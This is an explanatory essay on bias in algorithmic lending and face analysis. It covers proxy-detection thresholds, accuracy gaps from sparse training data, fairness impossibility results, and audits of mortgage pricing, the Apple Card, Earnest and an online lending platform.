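They argue that a model blind to a trait will, with enough data, inevitably find proxies for it if the trait causes the outcome or reflects something nobody can yet measure. The argument is theoretical and applies only where the trait carries information that the permitted inputs do not. The Federal Reserve Board's 2007 experiment in effect tested for the narrow kind of proxy discrimination, and credit history passed.

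### A threshold for proxies

Regulators have never said how strong a correlation must be before a lender has to act on it. Sharma (2026) proposes a numerical test in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

The test ignores the outcome and asks only how much an input reveals about the group, which Sharma calls its proxy capacity. A lender divides the input's values into ranges, such as ten equal slices of applicants by length of credit history, and finds the group's share of the people in each. It flags the input if the share in any one range reaches

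T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence the lender requires. B compares how common the range is inside and outside the group. If 38% of the group's members fall in a range and only 2% of other people do, then B is 19.

A single fixed threshold would treat small groups differently. For a group that makes up half of all applicants, a 95% share corresponds to B = 19. For a group that makes up 3%, a 95% share would require B of about 614, and almost nothing would count as a proxy for it. Fixing B instead gives each group its own threshold:

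| Group's share of all applicants | Threshold at B = 3 | Threshold at B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 11.7% | 28% | 72% |
| 3% | 8% | 37% |

Checking each range of an input's values separately catches proxies that an average would miss. Sharma created an artificial input in which a group making up 20% of the population was concentrated in one small range. In the most extreme version, the group made up 91% of the people in that range, above the 83% threshold, yet the ordinary correlation between the input and group membership was only 0.02.

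The test also misses many proxies. In Screen 2, the hiring screen with the distance penalty, 80% of group B and 20% of group A lived far away, so B is only 4. Distance would pass at a threshold of B = 19, even though the penalty lowered the selection-rate ratio to 0.67. Five independent clues with B = 2 would each pass too, though their combined B is 32. Sharma acknowledges that the test covers single inputs, not combinations, and recommends also checking for disparate impact. The test can't detect a skewed target either.

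Lenders that have to estimate their applicants' race, usually from surname and address, must also allow for errors in each group's estimated share. In one of Sharma's examples, a group makes up 95% of a range but appears to make up 86%, so the lender must lower the threshold to compensate. The method fails for postcodes, the most familiar proxy, if the estimate of race already uses the address.

### What it costs to remove a proxy

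Lenders typically delete the inputs they identify as proxies, which makes the model predict less well. Sharma measured this loss using 2018 California census data and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. At B = 3, education narrowly counted as a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", because that group made up a large share of the people without a high school diploma. At B = 19, education would not have counted as a proxy. Deleting it lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen lower earner, so that chance fell by a little under one percentage point. In artificial data with a more predictive proxy, deleting the proxy lowered AUC by four to five points.

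An alternative is to alter the input. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, had already made the legal case for this, arguing that blocking information about a group rarely protects it because other information takes its place. In Sharma's example, a very long credit history reveals that an applicant is old, so a lender could cap the figure and still distinguish short histories from medium ones.

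Sharma's general method uses a second model to correct the suspect input, based on the applicant's other inputs. The lender needs group data to train this second model but not to score new applicants. When the suspect input was education, a light correction reduced the strength of evidence from 3.2 to 2.4 and kept 89% of the accuracy that deleting education would have lost. A heavy correction reduced the strength to 1.2 and kept 51%. Adding random noise to the input instead reduced the strength only to 2.6 and kept about a tenth of that accuracy.

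These results concern accuracy and proxy capacity, and do not show that approval rates would become more equal. Sharma notes that the law on using group data this way is unsettled.

Lenders also object that some correlated inputs are legitimate and should stay unchanged. Credit scores differ clearly between racial groups, yet according to Sharma, practitioners have agreed that using them is not disparate treatment. Sharma suggests calculating B for accepted inputs like these and using the result as a reference point for others. That would make a lender's decisions more consistent, but it would also make existing practice the standard, so if an accepted input were a strong proxy, every weaker proxy would pass.

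In 2015, Barocas and Selbst found no obvious way to decide how much correlation with race or sex is too much, or how relevant an input must be to justify its use anyway. A better defense of credit history is that it records how people have handled debt, which fits the Federal Reserve Board's finding. That finding does not extend to the search queries, purchases and location records that Prince and Schwarcz describe firms feeding into their models since then.

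## 2016 to 2021: groups that the training data cover badly

A model without proxies can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Credit history passed the Federal Reserve Board's test for proxies, yet credit scores predict default less accurately for minority applicants than for others. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers measured similar gaps in accuracy in lending and face-analysis software, and found stereotypes in the data used by language software. The common explanation, that the training data contain too few examples of the group, fits some of these cases much better than others.

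### How scarcity becomes error

Training minimizes the average loss (the size of the model's errors) over all the records, so a small group has little influence on the model. Suppose a lender's model must use a single number for how much a recent job change adds to the risk of default. A job change adds 12 percentage points for the majority but only 2 for the minority, perhaps because more of the minority do seasonal work. If the minority makes up 5% of the records, job changes are equally common in both groups, and the loss is the squared error, then the number that minimizes the average loss is 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 2 = 11.5. That is 0.5 points too low for the majority and 9.5 points too high for the minority.

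With ten million records and the same 5% minority share, the number would still be 11.5. Raising the minority's share to 20% would lower it to 10, which is still 8 points too high for that group. The lender could instead re-weight the data so that both groups count equally. The number would then be 7, which is 5 points off for everyone. The average loss over the original records would rise from 4.75 to 25.

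A better remedy is to let the model use two numbers. Which one applies can depend on group membership, which the law restricts, or on an input such as the type of work. The model then needs enough minority records to estimate the second number. If about 10% of people default, an estimate from 500 records is typically off by 1.3 percentage points due to chance, compared with 0.3 points for 9,500 records. Four times as many records would halve the error.

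Adding more people to the data does not fix other faults. The data may hold less information, or less accurate information, about each member of a group, as when photographs are underexposed. A group may also appear often but mostly in stereotyped roles.

### Guessing sex from a photograph

In 2017 several companies sold software that labeled a face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of these products on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker".

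The researchers needed new photographs because existing sets had few darker-skinned people. In a US government test set designed to be geographically diverse, about 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A product could score well on such a set even if it worked badly for those women.

| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
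| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall accuracy of the three products ranged from 88% to 94%. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the sample but 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the product.

The European parliaments tended to publish sharper photographs, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African parliament, whose photographs were consistently good and showed the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's product made errors only on darker-skinned women, whom it misclassified 23.8% of the time. This check is useful but small, since it included only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

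None of the companies disclosed their training data, so the study could not prove that a shortage of examples caused the errors. Skin color alone can't explain them, because Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting as a woman that are more common among darker-skinned people.

### Recognizing a person

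People have often cited *Gender Shades* as evidence about face recognition, which it did not test. Face recognition software converts two photographs into lists of numbers and reports a match if the similarity between the lists exceeds a cut-off. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

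The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a much larger test of this software, reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). It covered 189 algorithms and used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from US government files. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. With good-quality photographs, false positive rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also higher for women than for men. But a few of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

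False negative rates depend heavily on how the photo is taken. In US mugshots, which police take with standardized equipment, Black and white people had the lowest rates. In the lower-quality photos taken at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Better cameras and lighting would help reduce these errors.

False positives occur even with excellent photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-representation in the training data as a possible cause. If a program was trained on few faces from a group, it may not learn the features that distinguish members of that group, and so give two strangers a high similarity score. In 2019 some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which is consistent with this explanation. However, NIST did not test what caused the differences.

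Face recognition has since become much more accurate, but large relative gaps between groups remain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reviews NIST's more recent results. At a fixed false positive rate, the share of true matches that the software missed in one-to-one comparisons fell by two thirds between 2020 and 2025. With the ten best algorithms in March 2025, however, West Africans had about 23 times as many false positives as Eastern Europeans on average, and women had 4.6 times as many as men.

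The most extreme result came when NIST tested the top algorithm on photographs of different people of the same sex, age group and region. It wrongly matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 attempts, and West African women over 65 about once in 50. Ratios between such small groups are unreliable, and mislabeled photographs may inflate them if some countries' records contain more mistakes. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation that his firm finds racial differences of a factor of only about 1.5 in practice.

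The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports tests of the algorithm that British police were using to search about 19 million custody photographs, roughly 25,000 times a month. At the police's usual setting, the algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. But it was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups than for others, in what the Home Office called a limited set of circumstances.

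At a lower setting, false positive rates were 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. The rate for Black people averages over a large difference between men (0.4%) and women (9.9%). Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully argued against a measure that addressed the bias because it produced fewer potential suspects.

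The Home Office has bought a different algorithm and reports that it can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups. Trained staff also check every possible match, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that people, too, are better at recognizing faces of their own race, and that they miss many of the software's mistakes.

### Stereotypes in the statistics of words

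Language software associated women with housework, but not because written English rarely mentions women. In the mid-2010s, such software commonly represented each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. A program calculated each word's list from the words that appeared near it in a huge collection of text, so words used in similar contexts got similar lists.

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* from an analogy that a word embedding completed. They also generated pairs of words that differed in the way "she" differs from "he", and asked ten people to judge each pair. All ten considered "midwife" and "doctor" a biased pair, and nine said the same of "registered nurse" and "physician".

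The researchers then adjusted the embeddings so that words that should be neutral, such as occupation names, were no closer to "he" than to "she". They did not change pairs such as "hen" and "cock", where gender is part of the meaning. After the correction, eight people still judged the pair "hostess" and "bartender" to be biased, but many of the other pairs received five or fewer such votes.

In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan developed a more systematic measure, the Word Embedding Association Test. As *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) explains, the test relies on cosine similarity, which is higher when the lists of numbers representing two words point in closer directions. If a first name has an average similarity of 0.30 to a set of pleasant words and 0.20 to a set of unpleasant ones, its association with pleasantness is 0.10.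 The test compares these associations between two sets of names.

Caliskan and her colleagues modeled the Word Embedding Association Test on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure people's automatic associations. According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), they found the same biases in embeddings that psychologists had found in people. For example, European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found the same racial difference with a larger set of emotional words, but no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names.

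These tests measure associations in the data and show how a program could come to react to a name without anyone intending it. They do not show that any employer's software treated an applicant worse. Training on more text of the same kind would only make the program's estimate of the stereotype more precise.

Training can even exaggerate a stereotype. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* cites research on image-labeling models that were more gender-biased than their training pictures. This could happen if, for example, 70% of the people cooking in the pictures are women. A model that can't detect a cook's sex will then be right most often by labeling every cook a woman, which raises the share of women from 70% to 100%.

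### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, provide the most detailed evidence on lending. They linked the credit records of 50 million Americans to data on mortgages and lenders, and inferred each person's race from name and address. They measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default among mortgage applicants.

Lenders never find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, over the next two years. The score's AUC, the chance that it ranks a person who repays above one who defaults, was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.787 for the poorest quarter of applicants and 0.868 for everyone else.

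A less precise score can hurt good borrowers even if it is right on average. Suppose creditworthiness averages 50 in two groups and varies equally in both (a variance of 100), but the random error in the score has a variance of 25 in group A and 100 in group B. A sensible lender discounts a noisy score by pulling it toward the average:

best estimate = 50 + [100 / (100 + error variance)] × (score − 50)

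An applicant from group A with a score of 70 gets an estimate of 66, and one from group B with the same score gets 60. If the cut-off is 63, the lender approves only the applicant from group A. The same adjustment makes applicants from group B with very low scores look safer than applicants from group A with similar scores.

To find out whether model design was to blame, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, 22.9% of whom belonged to minorities. They tried separate models for each group, which removes the need for one rule to fit everyone. They also tried re-weighting the data so that both groups counted equally. The AUCs for their most accurate type of model were:

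| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 only | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| One model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| Separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| One model, re-weighted | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

The new models used 219 facts from each credit file and predicted default better for both groups, but most of the gap remained. Separate models and re-weighting made almost no difference because much the same facts predicted default in both groups. These methods can help when two groups need different rules.

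The contents of the credit files mattered much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before or had never had a mortgage. Differences in the mix of files accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap by race and 53% of the gap by income.

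The term "thin file" describes only part of the problem. Blattner and Nelson count a file as thin if it has fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. Thin files with no defaults were about equally common among minority and non-minority applicants, at 14% and 15%, but thin files with a serious default were more than twice as common among minority applicants, at 24% compared with 11%.

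The rest of the accuracy gap was largest among people with no past defaults. Adding payday-loan records did not narrow it, although minority borrowers may use payday lenders more often and these lenders do not report to the main credit bureaus. One possible reason for the gap is that minority borrowers' incomes are more volatile, which would make a first default harder to predict from any credit file.

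Blattner and Nelson also used a model of mortgage lending to estimate how this noise affects approval rates. Lenders approved 54.5% of non-minority applicants and 37.4% of minority applicants. If scores were equally precise for both groups, the minority rate would rise to 45.4%, closing nearly half of the gap. Most of the remaining gap reflects differences in default risk, which the simulation left unchanged. For low-income applicants, the approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points, because better information would also reveal more bad risks. The estimates for this group are also less certain.

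### When collecting more data helps

The usual advice is to collect more data about the group, which has worked for face recognition. After *Gender Shades*, Microsoft rebalanced its training data and quickly made its product much more accurate for darker-skinned women, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation also found that some face recognition companies reduced their relative gaps between groups within two or three years of their first NIST evaluation, while other companies' gaps stayed the same or grew.

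A training set can have equal numbers of faces from each group and still represent the groups differently. BUPT-Balancedface has equal numbers of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, but later analysis showed that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the pictures. Some experiments with balanced data have still produced unequal accuracy, and in a few cases less balanced data gave fairer results. Companies keep their training data private, so outsiders can't tell how much of today's gap in accuracy between groups comes from imbalance.

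Adding more people with short, uninformative files to the data used for credit scores would do little, because lenders need more information about each applicant. Records of bank deposits and withdrawals might provide it for someone who has never borrowed. But as the payday-loan result shows, a new source of data may not narrow the gap.

Some of the missing information does not exist yet, because people whom lenders turn down can't build a record of repaying loans. Their next credit scores will therefore be imprecise too. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggests that lenders approve some applicants with fairly low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. Some of those borrowers will default, which costs the lender money and damages the borrowers' credit records.

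## 2018 to 2026: what audits of real loans found

A lender's records show whom it approved, what it charged and who repaid. Auditors with these records can still disagree about whether the lender was fair, because the common measures of fairness conflict when groups default at different rates. Researchers proved that the measures conflict in this way in 2016 and 2017, during a dispute about criminal courts.

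### Why one score cannot pass every test

Suppose a model flags the applicants it predicts will default, and the lender refuses them. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that within any group the model's false positive rate depends on three other numbers:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers, people who would have repaid, whom the model flags. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that would default. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would default. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag.

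The formula comes from counting borrowers. Flagged defaulters make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for each of them the model also flags, on average, (1 − PPV) / PPV good borrowers. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that the model flags by mistake. Dividing that by 1 − p gives the share of good borrowers that it flags by mistake.

Take two groups of 1,000 applicants with default rates of 10% and 20%, and a model with a PPV of 0.5 and an FNR of 0.4 in both:

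| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Good borrowers flagged | 60 | 120 |
| All good borrowers | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 15% |

In both groups, flagged applicants have a 50% chance of default, and the model catches 60% of defaulters. Yet the lender refuses applicants who would repay more than twice as often in B as in A. It approves 88% of applicants from A and 76% from B, a ratio of 0.86, so it would pass the four-fifths test.

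The lender could lower group B's false positive rate to 6.7%, but one of the other numbers would have to change. If the PPV stayed at 0.5, the model would miss 73% of the defaulters in B instead of 40%. If the model still caught 60% of them, 69% of the people refused in B would have to be defaulters, compared with 50% in A, and members of group A could complain that the lender refused them on weaker evidence.

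The dispute behind Chouldechova's work concerned COMPAS, a commercial score that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants went on to reoffend. Both sides could be right because the groups' overall reoffending rates differed. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so no adjustment to the score could have satisfied both sides.

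Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give a probability instead of a flag. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, the average score among defaulters is the same in both groups, and so is the average among people who repay. All three can hold only if both groups default at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

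The two groups of loan applicants show why. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals the group's base rate. Let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of people who repay, and suppose both are the same in A and B. Then:

A: 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.1

B: 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.2

Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by ten gives x − y = 1. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so x must be 1 and y must be 0. Every defaulter therefore scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Human loan officers who estimate risk face the same limit.

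The mathematics does not determine which condition to give up, but US lending law offers some guidance. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for terms that differ between groups. Auditors therefore usually check whether equally risky people got equal terms, a standard closer to calibration than to equal error rates.

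### What borrowers pay for a mortgage

Mortgages are a good place to look for unequal prices because lenders often do not bear the risk of default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created, buy many mortgages and guarantee them against default. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures others. If two borrowers fall into the same risk category and one pays a higher rate, the lender can't easily justify the difference by the risk of default.

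Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates on both types of loan than other borrowers of equivalent risk, particularly in neighborhoods with a large minority population. They estimate that the difference cost minority borrowers more than $450 million a year.

They also compared ordinary lenders with fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely heavily on algorithms. For mortgages sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the racial gap in interest rates was about the same at both types of lender. For FHA mortgages, the gap was smaller at fintech lenders, both for loans issued from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Replacing the loan officer seems to have narrowed the gap mainly for FHA mortgages.

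An algorithm might produce such a gap by charging more to people who are less likely to compare offers. It could use borrowers' locations or habits to predict who is likely to accept the first price, without any data on race. Coots and colleagues think this would probably be unlawful if it raised prices for a protected group, since courts have rejected "market forces" as an excuse for unequal loan terms.

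Researchers from Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute reached a more favorable conclusion about fintech lenders, finding little or no racial gap in their terms, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending*. They adjusted for the factors that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use to price risk, and also for loan size. A small mortgage costs nearly as much to process as a large one, so lenders have a reason to charge higher rates on small loans. If minority borrowers take out smaller loans on average, adjusting for size removes the part of the gap caused by these higher rates. Whether an auditor should remove it is partly a legal question, because the cost of processing a loan is unrelated to the borrower's creditworthiness.

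### What a more flexible model changes

Lenders have been replacing traditional statistical models with machine learning, which can find more complicated patterns. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues simulated this change in *Predictably Unequal?* (2020; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022), using records of 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. They compared two models that did not use race. The traditional model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about the borrower. The machine learning model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, so the effect of one fact can depend on the others.

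Replacing a lending model with a more accurate one helps some borrowers and hurts others, even if nothing about the borrowers changes. Suppose applicants fall into three equally large bands by credit score, and 12% of the lowest band, 4% of the middle band and 2% of the highest band default. A model that can only fit a straight line predicts 11%, 6% and 1%. A flexible model predicts the true rates. Both models predict 6% on average, but the flexible model rates the middle band as safer and the other two as riskier. If a group has few members in the middle band, few of them will benefit from the change, even though the model has learned nothing about the group itself.

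Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' summary of *Predictably unequal?* reports that about 65% of white and Asian borrowers in the mortgage data looked safer under the random forest, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

The random forest's unequal effect came mostly from its flexibility, not from inferring borrowers' race from the other inputs, which would be proxy discrimination in the narrow sense. To test this, the researchers added race to each model and measured how much the predictions improved. Roughly 90% of the gain in AUC, the measure of how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, came from the random forest's flexibility, and about 10% came from information about race.

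Fuster and colleagues then estimated whom competing lenders would approve under each model, and at what price. The table gives each group's average interest rate in percentage points above or below the market average:

| | Approved, traditional | Approved, random forest | Rate, traditional | Rate, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
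| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 |

Approvals rose in every group, but most for Black applicants, so the ratio of Black to white approval rates went from 0.86 to 0.87. However, the gap between Black and white borrowers' interest rates widened from 0.105 to 0.150 percentage points. On a $200,000 mortgage, that gap grew from about $210 to $300 a year.

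Some of the increase comes from newly approved borrowers, who are riskier and pay more. Among people both models would approve, average rates fell by about 0.02 points for white and Asian borrowers and rose by about 0.01 points for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

These are estimates of what lenders would do, based on loans that earlier lenders had approved. The simulation also assumes that competition keeps prices in line with predicted risk. The mortgage prices that Bartlett and colleagues studied give some reason to doubt this.

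### The Apple Card complaint

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple replied that he had also received much better terms than his wife. Apple had launched the card that August with Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions. Customer service staff could not explain the difference, and many people suspected the bank's algorithm. Within days Goldman Sachs raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

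The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) cleared the bank that issued the card of unlawful discrimination. The Department analyzed applications submitted by nearly 400,000 New Yorkers between the card's launch and the first complaints. It used regression, a statistical method that compares applicants while holding other factors constant, and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The bank also gave the Department lawful reasons for its decision on each person who had complained, such as debts, income or missed payments.

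A husband and wife are two different applicants, so comparing them is not a true swap test. The Department found that couples who shared bank accounts typically had different credit scores. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. Apple Card customers also could not add a spouse as an authorized user, so each spouse had to apply and qualify alone.

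The Department's regression could show whether the bank treated women differently from men with similar credit files, but not whether the files measured women's risk correctly. If women default less often than men with the same credit score, debts and income, a model that doesn't use sex will overestimate the women's risk and give them worse terms than they deserve. A regression that holds all the model's inputs constant will still find no difference between women and men, because the model gives the same answer to anyone with the same inputs. Coots and colleagues raise this problem about regression audits of lending in general. Outsiders can't judge how serious the problem was in the Apple Card case, because the Department did not publish the regression results or list the factors it held constant.

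The Department did criticize Goldman Sachs's customer service. At first, applicants who disliked their credit limit had to wait six months to appeal, and federal law required an explanation only if the bank refused credit altogether. The bank had tried using past purchases of Apple devices to assess applicants with little credit history, but dropped this because it did not make the decisions more accurate.

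### A college's default rate as an input

In July 2025 Massachusetts settled a case against Earnest, a private student lender, for $2.5 million. The attorney general's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), presents it as a case about artificial intelligence. The settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes something closer to an old-fashioned scorecard, with inputs and weights that people chose because they expected them to predict default. Earnest denied the allegations and did not admit to breaking the law.

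The clearest allegation of proxy discrimination concerned the cohort default rate, which the US Department of Education calculates for each college from its former students' loan defaults. Until September 2017, Earnest used this rate in the score that helped decide who could refinance a student loan and at what interest rate. An applicant could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. The attorney general alleged that this happened to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to white applicants.

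The settlement does not give the size of the gap or establish whether the college's default rate helped predict repayment among applicants with similar finances. Its predictive value would have mattered to Earnest's defense if the case had gone to court.

The attorney general also alleged that until 2018 Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendation on approval or price, and that the company had no written policy on when they should. They could, for example, offer a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. According to the attorney general, Earnest later designed a model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce decisions from its refinancing business. If so, the model had the same kind of target as the admissions program at St George's, which was developed to match the decisions of the people it replaced.

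Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before considering whether they could repay. When staff refused someone for a reason that was not on a drop-down menu, they picked another from the menu, so some applicants received a false explanation.

The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires annual tests and bars the company from using the cohort default rate or a college's rank. Earnest must also keep each applicant's inputs, predicted risk, price and any repayment history. An auditor could use those records to check whether the predictions were right for each group and whether similar applicants got similar answers.

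### Comparing profits instead of default rates

Coots and her colleagues obtained records from a large US online lending platform. Their main data cover 79,251 unsecured three-year personal loans issued in 2019. The average loan was $9,397, at an annual percentage rate (APR) of 19.6%. The platform's software decided whom to approve and what to charge without human involvement, and its model did not use race or sex. The lender gave the researchers all of the model's inputs but withheld its risk scores.

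The simplest audit would compare prices. Black borrowers paid an average APR of 20.2% and white borrowers 19.4%, but the difference might reflect risk. Default rates can also differ between groups when a lender applies the same rule to both and makes no mistakes, so a high default rate among a group's approved members doesn't prove that the lender was lenient toward that group. Suppose a lender knows everyone's risk of default exactly and approves anyone below 10%. If half of group A's approved applicants have a 2% risk and half have a 4% risk, 3% of them will default. If half of group B's have a 4% risk and half have an 8% risk, 6% will default.

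Economists call this problem inframarginality. An average over all approved borrowers includes many who were well inside the cut-off, so it reveals little about how the lender treated people close to it. Chouldechova notes that, for the same reason, a calibrated score can have a different positive predictive value (PPV) in each group.

Coots and her colleagues compared profits instead, using an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender sets each borrower's interest rate to match that borrower's risk, it should earn about the same return on every group. Imagine one-year loans on which defaulters repay nothing, and a lender that wants to earn 8%. The interest rate then has to satisfy

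(1 − risk) × (1 + interest rate) = 1.08

A borrower with a 5% risk should pay 13.7%, and one with a 10% risk should pay 20%. If the lender wrongly thinks both have an 8% risk, it will charge both 17.4%, earning 11.5% on borrowers like the first and 5.7% on borrowers like the second. High profits on a group are therefore a sign that the lender overcharged its members relative to their risk, and low profits that it undercharged them.

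For real loans, which borrowers repay month by month, the researchers added up each group's payments and calculated the internal rate of return. This is the annual interest rate at which the payments, discounted for the time the lender waited for them, equal the amount lent.

| Borrowers | Average APR | Defaulted | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
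| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Women paid almost the same rate as men but defaulted less often, so the lender earned more from them. Black borrowers defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers but paid a slightly lower rate. They paid more than white borrowers, but not by enough to cover their higher risk. The comparison of profits therefore suggests that the platform's prices favored Black borrowers, although a comparison of prices alone would have suggested bias against them. The gaps are modest in dollar terms. The extra 0.8 percentage points that the lender earned on women comes to $40 a year on a $5,000 balance.

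This result points in the opposite direction from the mortgage study by Bartlett and colleagues, although Robert Bartlett worked on both. Both results can be right, because the mortgage study covers many lenders, which often had little default risk to price, while the later study covers a single platform whose prices depended on predicting default.

### Why the returns differed

A gap in profits is weaker evidence if the lender wanted different profits from different borrowers. This platform set higher target returns for riskier loans, so it might have accepted lower returns from unusually safe borrowers. But Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the platform's targets for them were among the highest. Their loans should therefore have been more profitable than the others.

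Borrowers' behavior could also have produced the gap. Men and Black applicants might have shopped around more and accepted only the cheapest offers. Coots and her colleagues tested this on a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. They estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for. The estimated returns were still lowest for Black applicants and men. These estimates are rough because they use a simple formula, fitted to people who borrowed, to predict what the lender would have earned from approved applicants who didn't.

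The researchers favor the explanation that the lender's model predicted risk inaccurately. Because they did not have the lender's score, they trained their own model on the same inputs, again without race or sex. Its predictions matched actual default rates for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men. It considerably underestimated default rates for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them for women.

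The lender's score might not have had the same errors as the rebuilt model, so the researchers also looked at the APRs the lender charged. Since APRs should rise with the lender's own estimate of risk, borrowers with the same APR should default about equally often. At the same APR, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. This is better evidence about the lender's model because it does not depend on the reconstruction, but it can't show how much of the gap in profits the errors explain.

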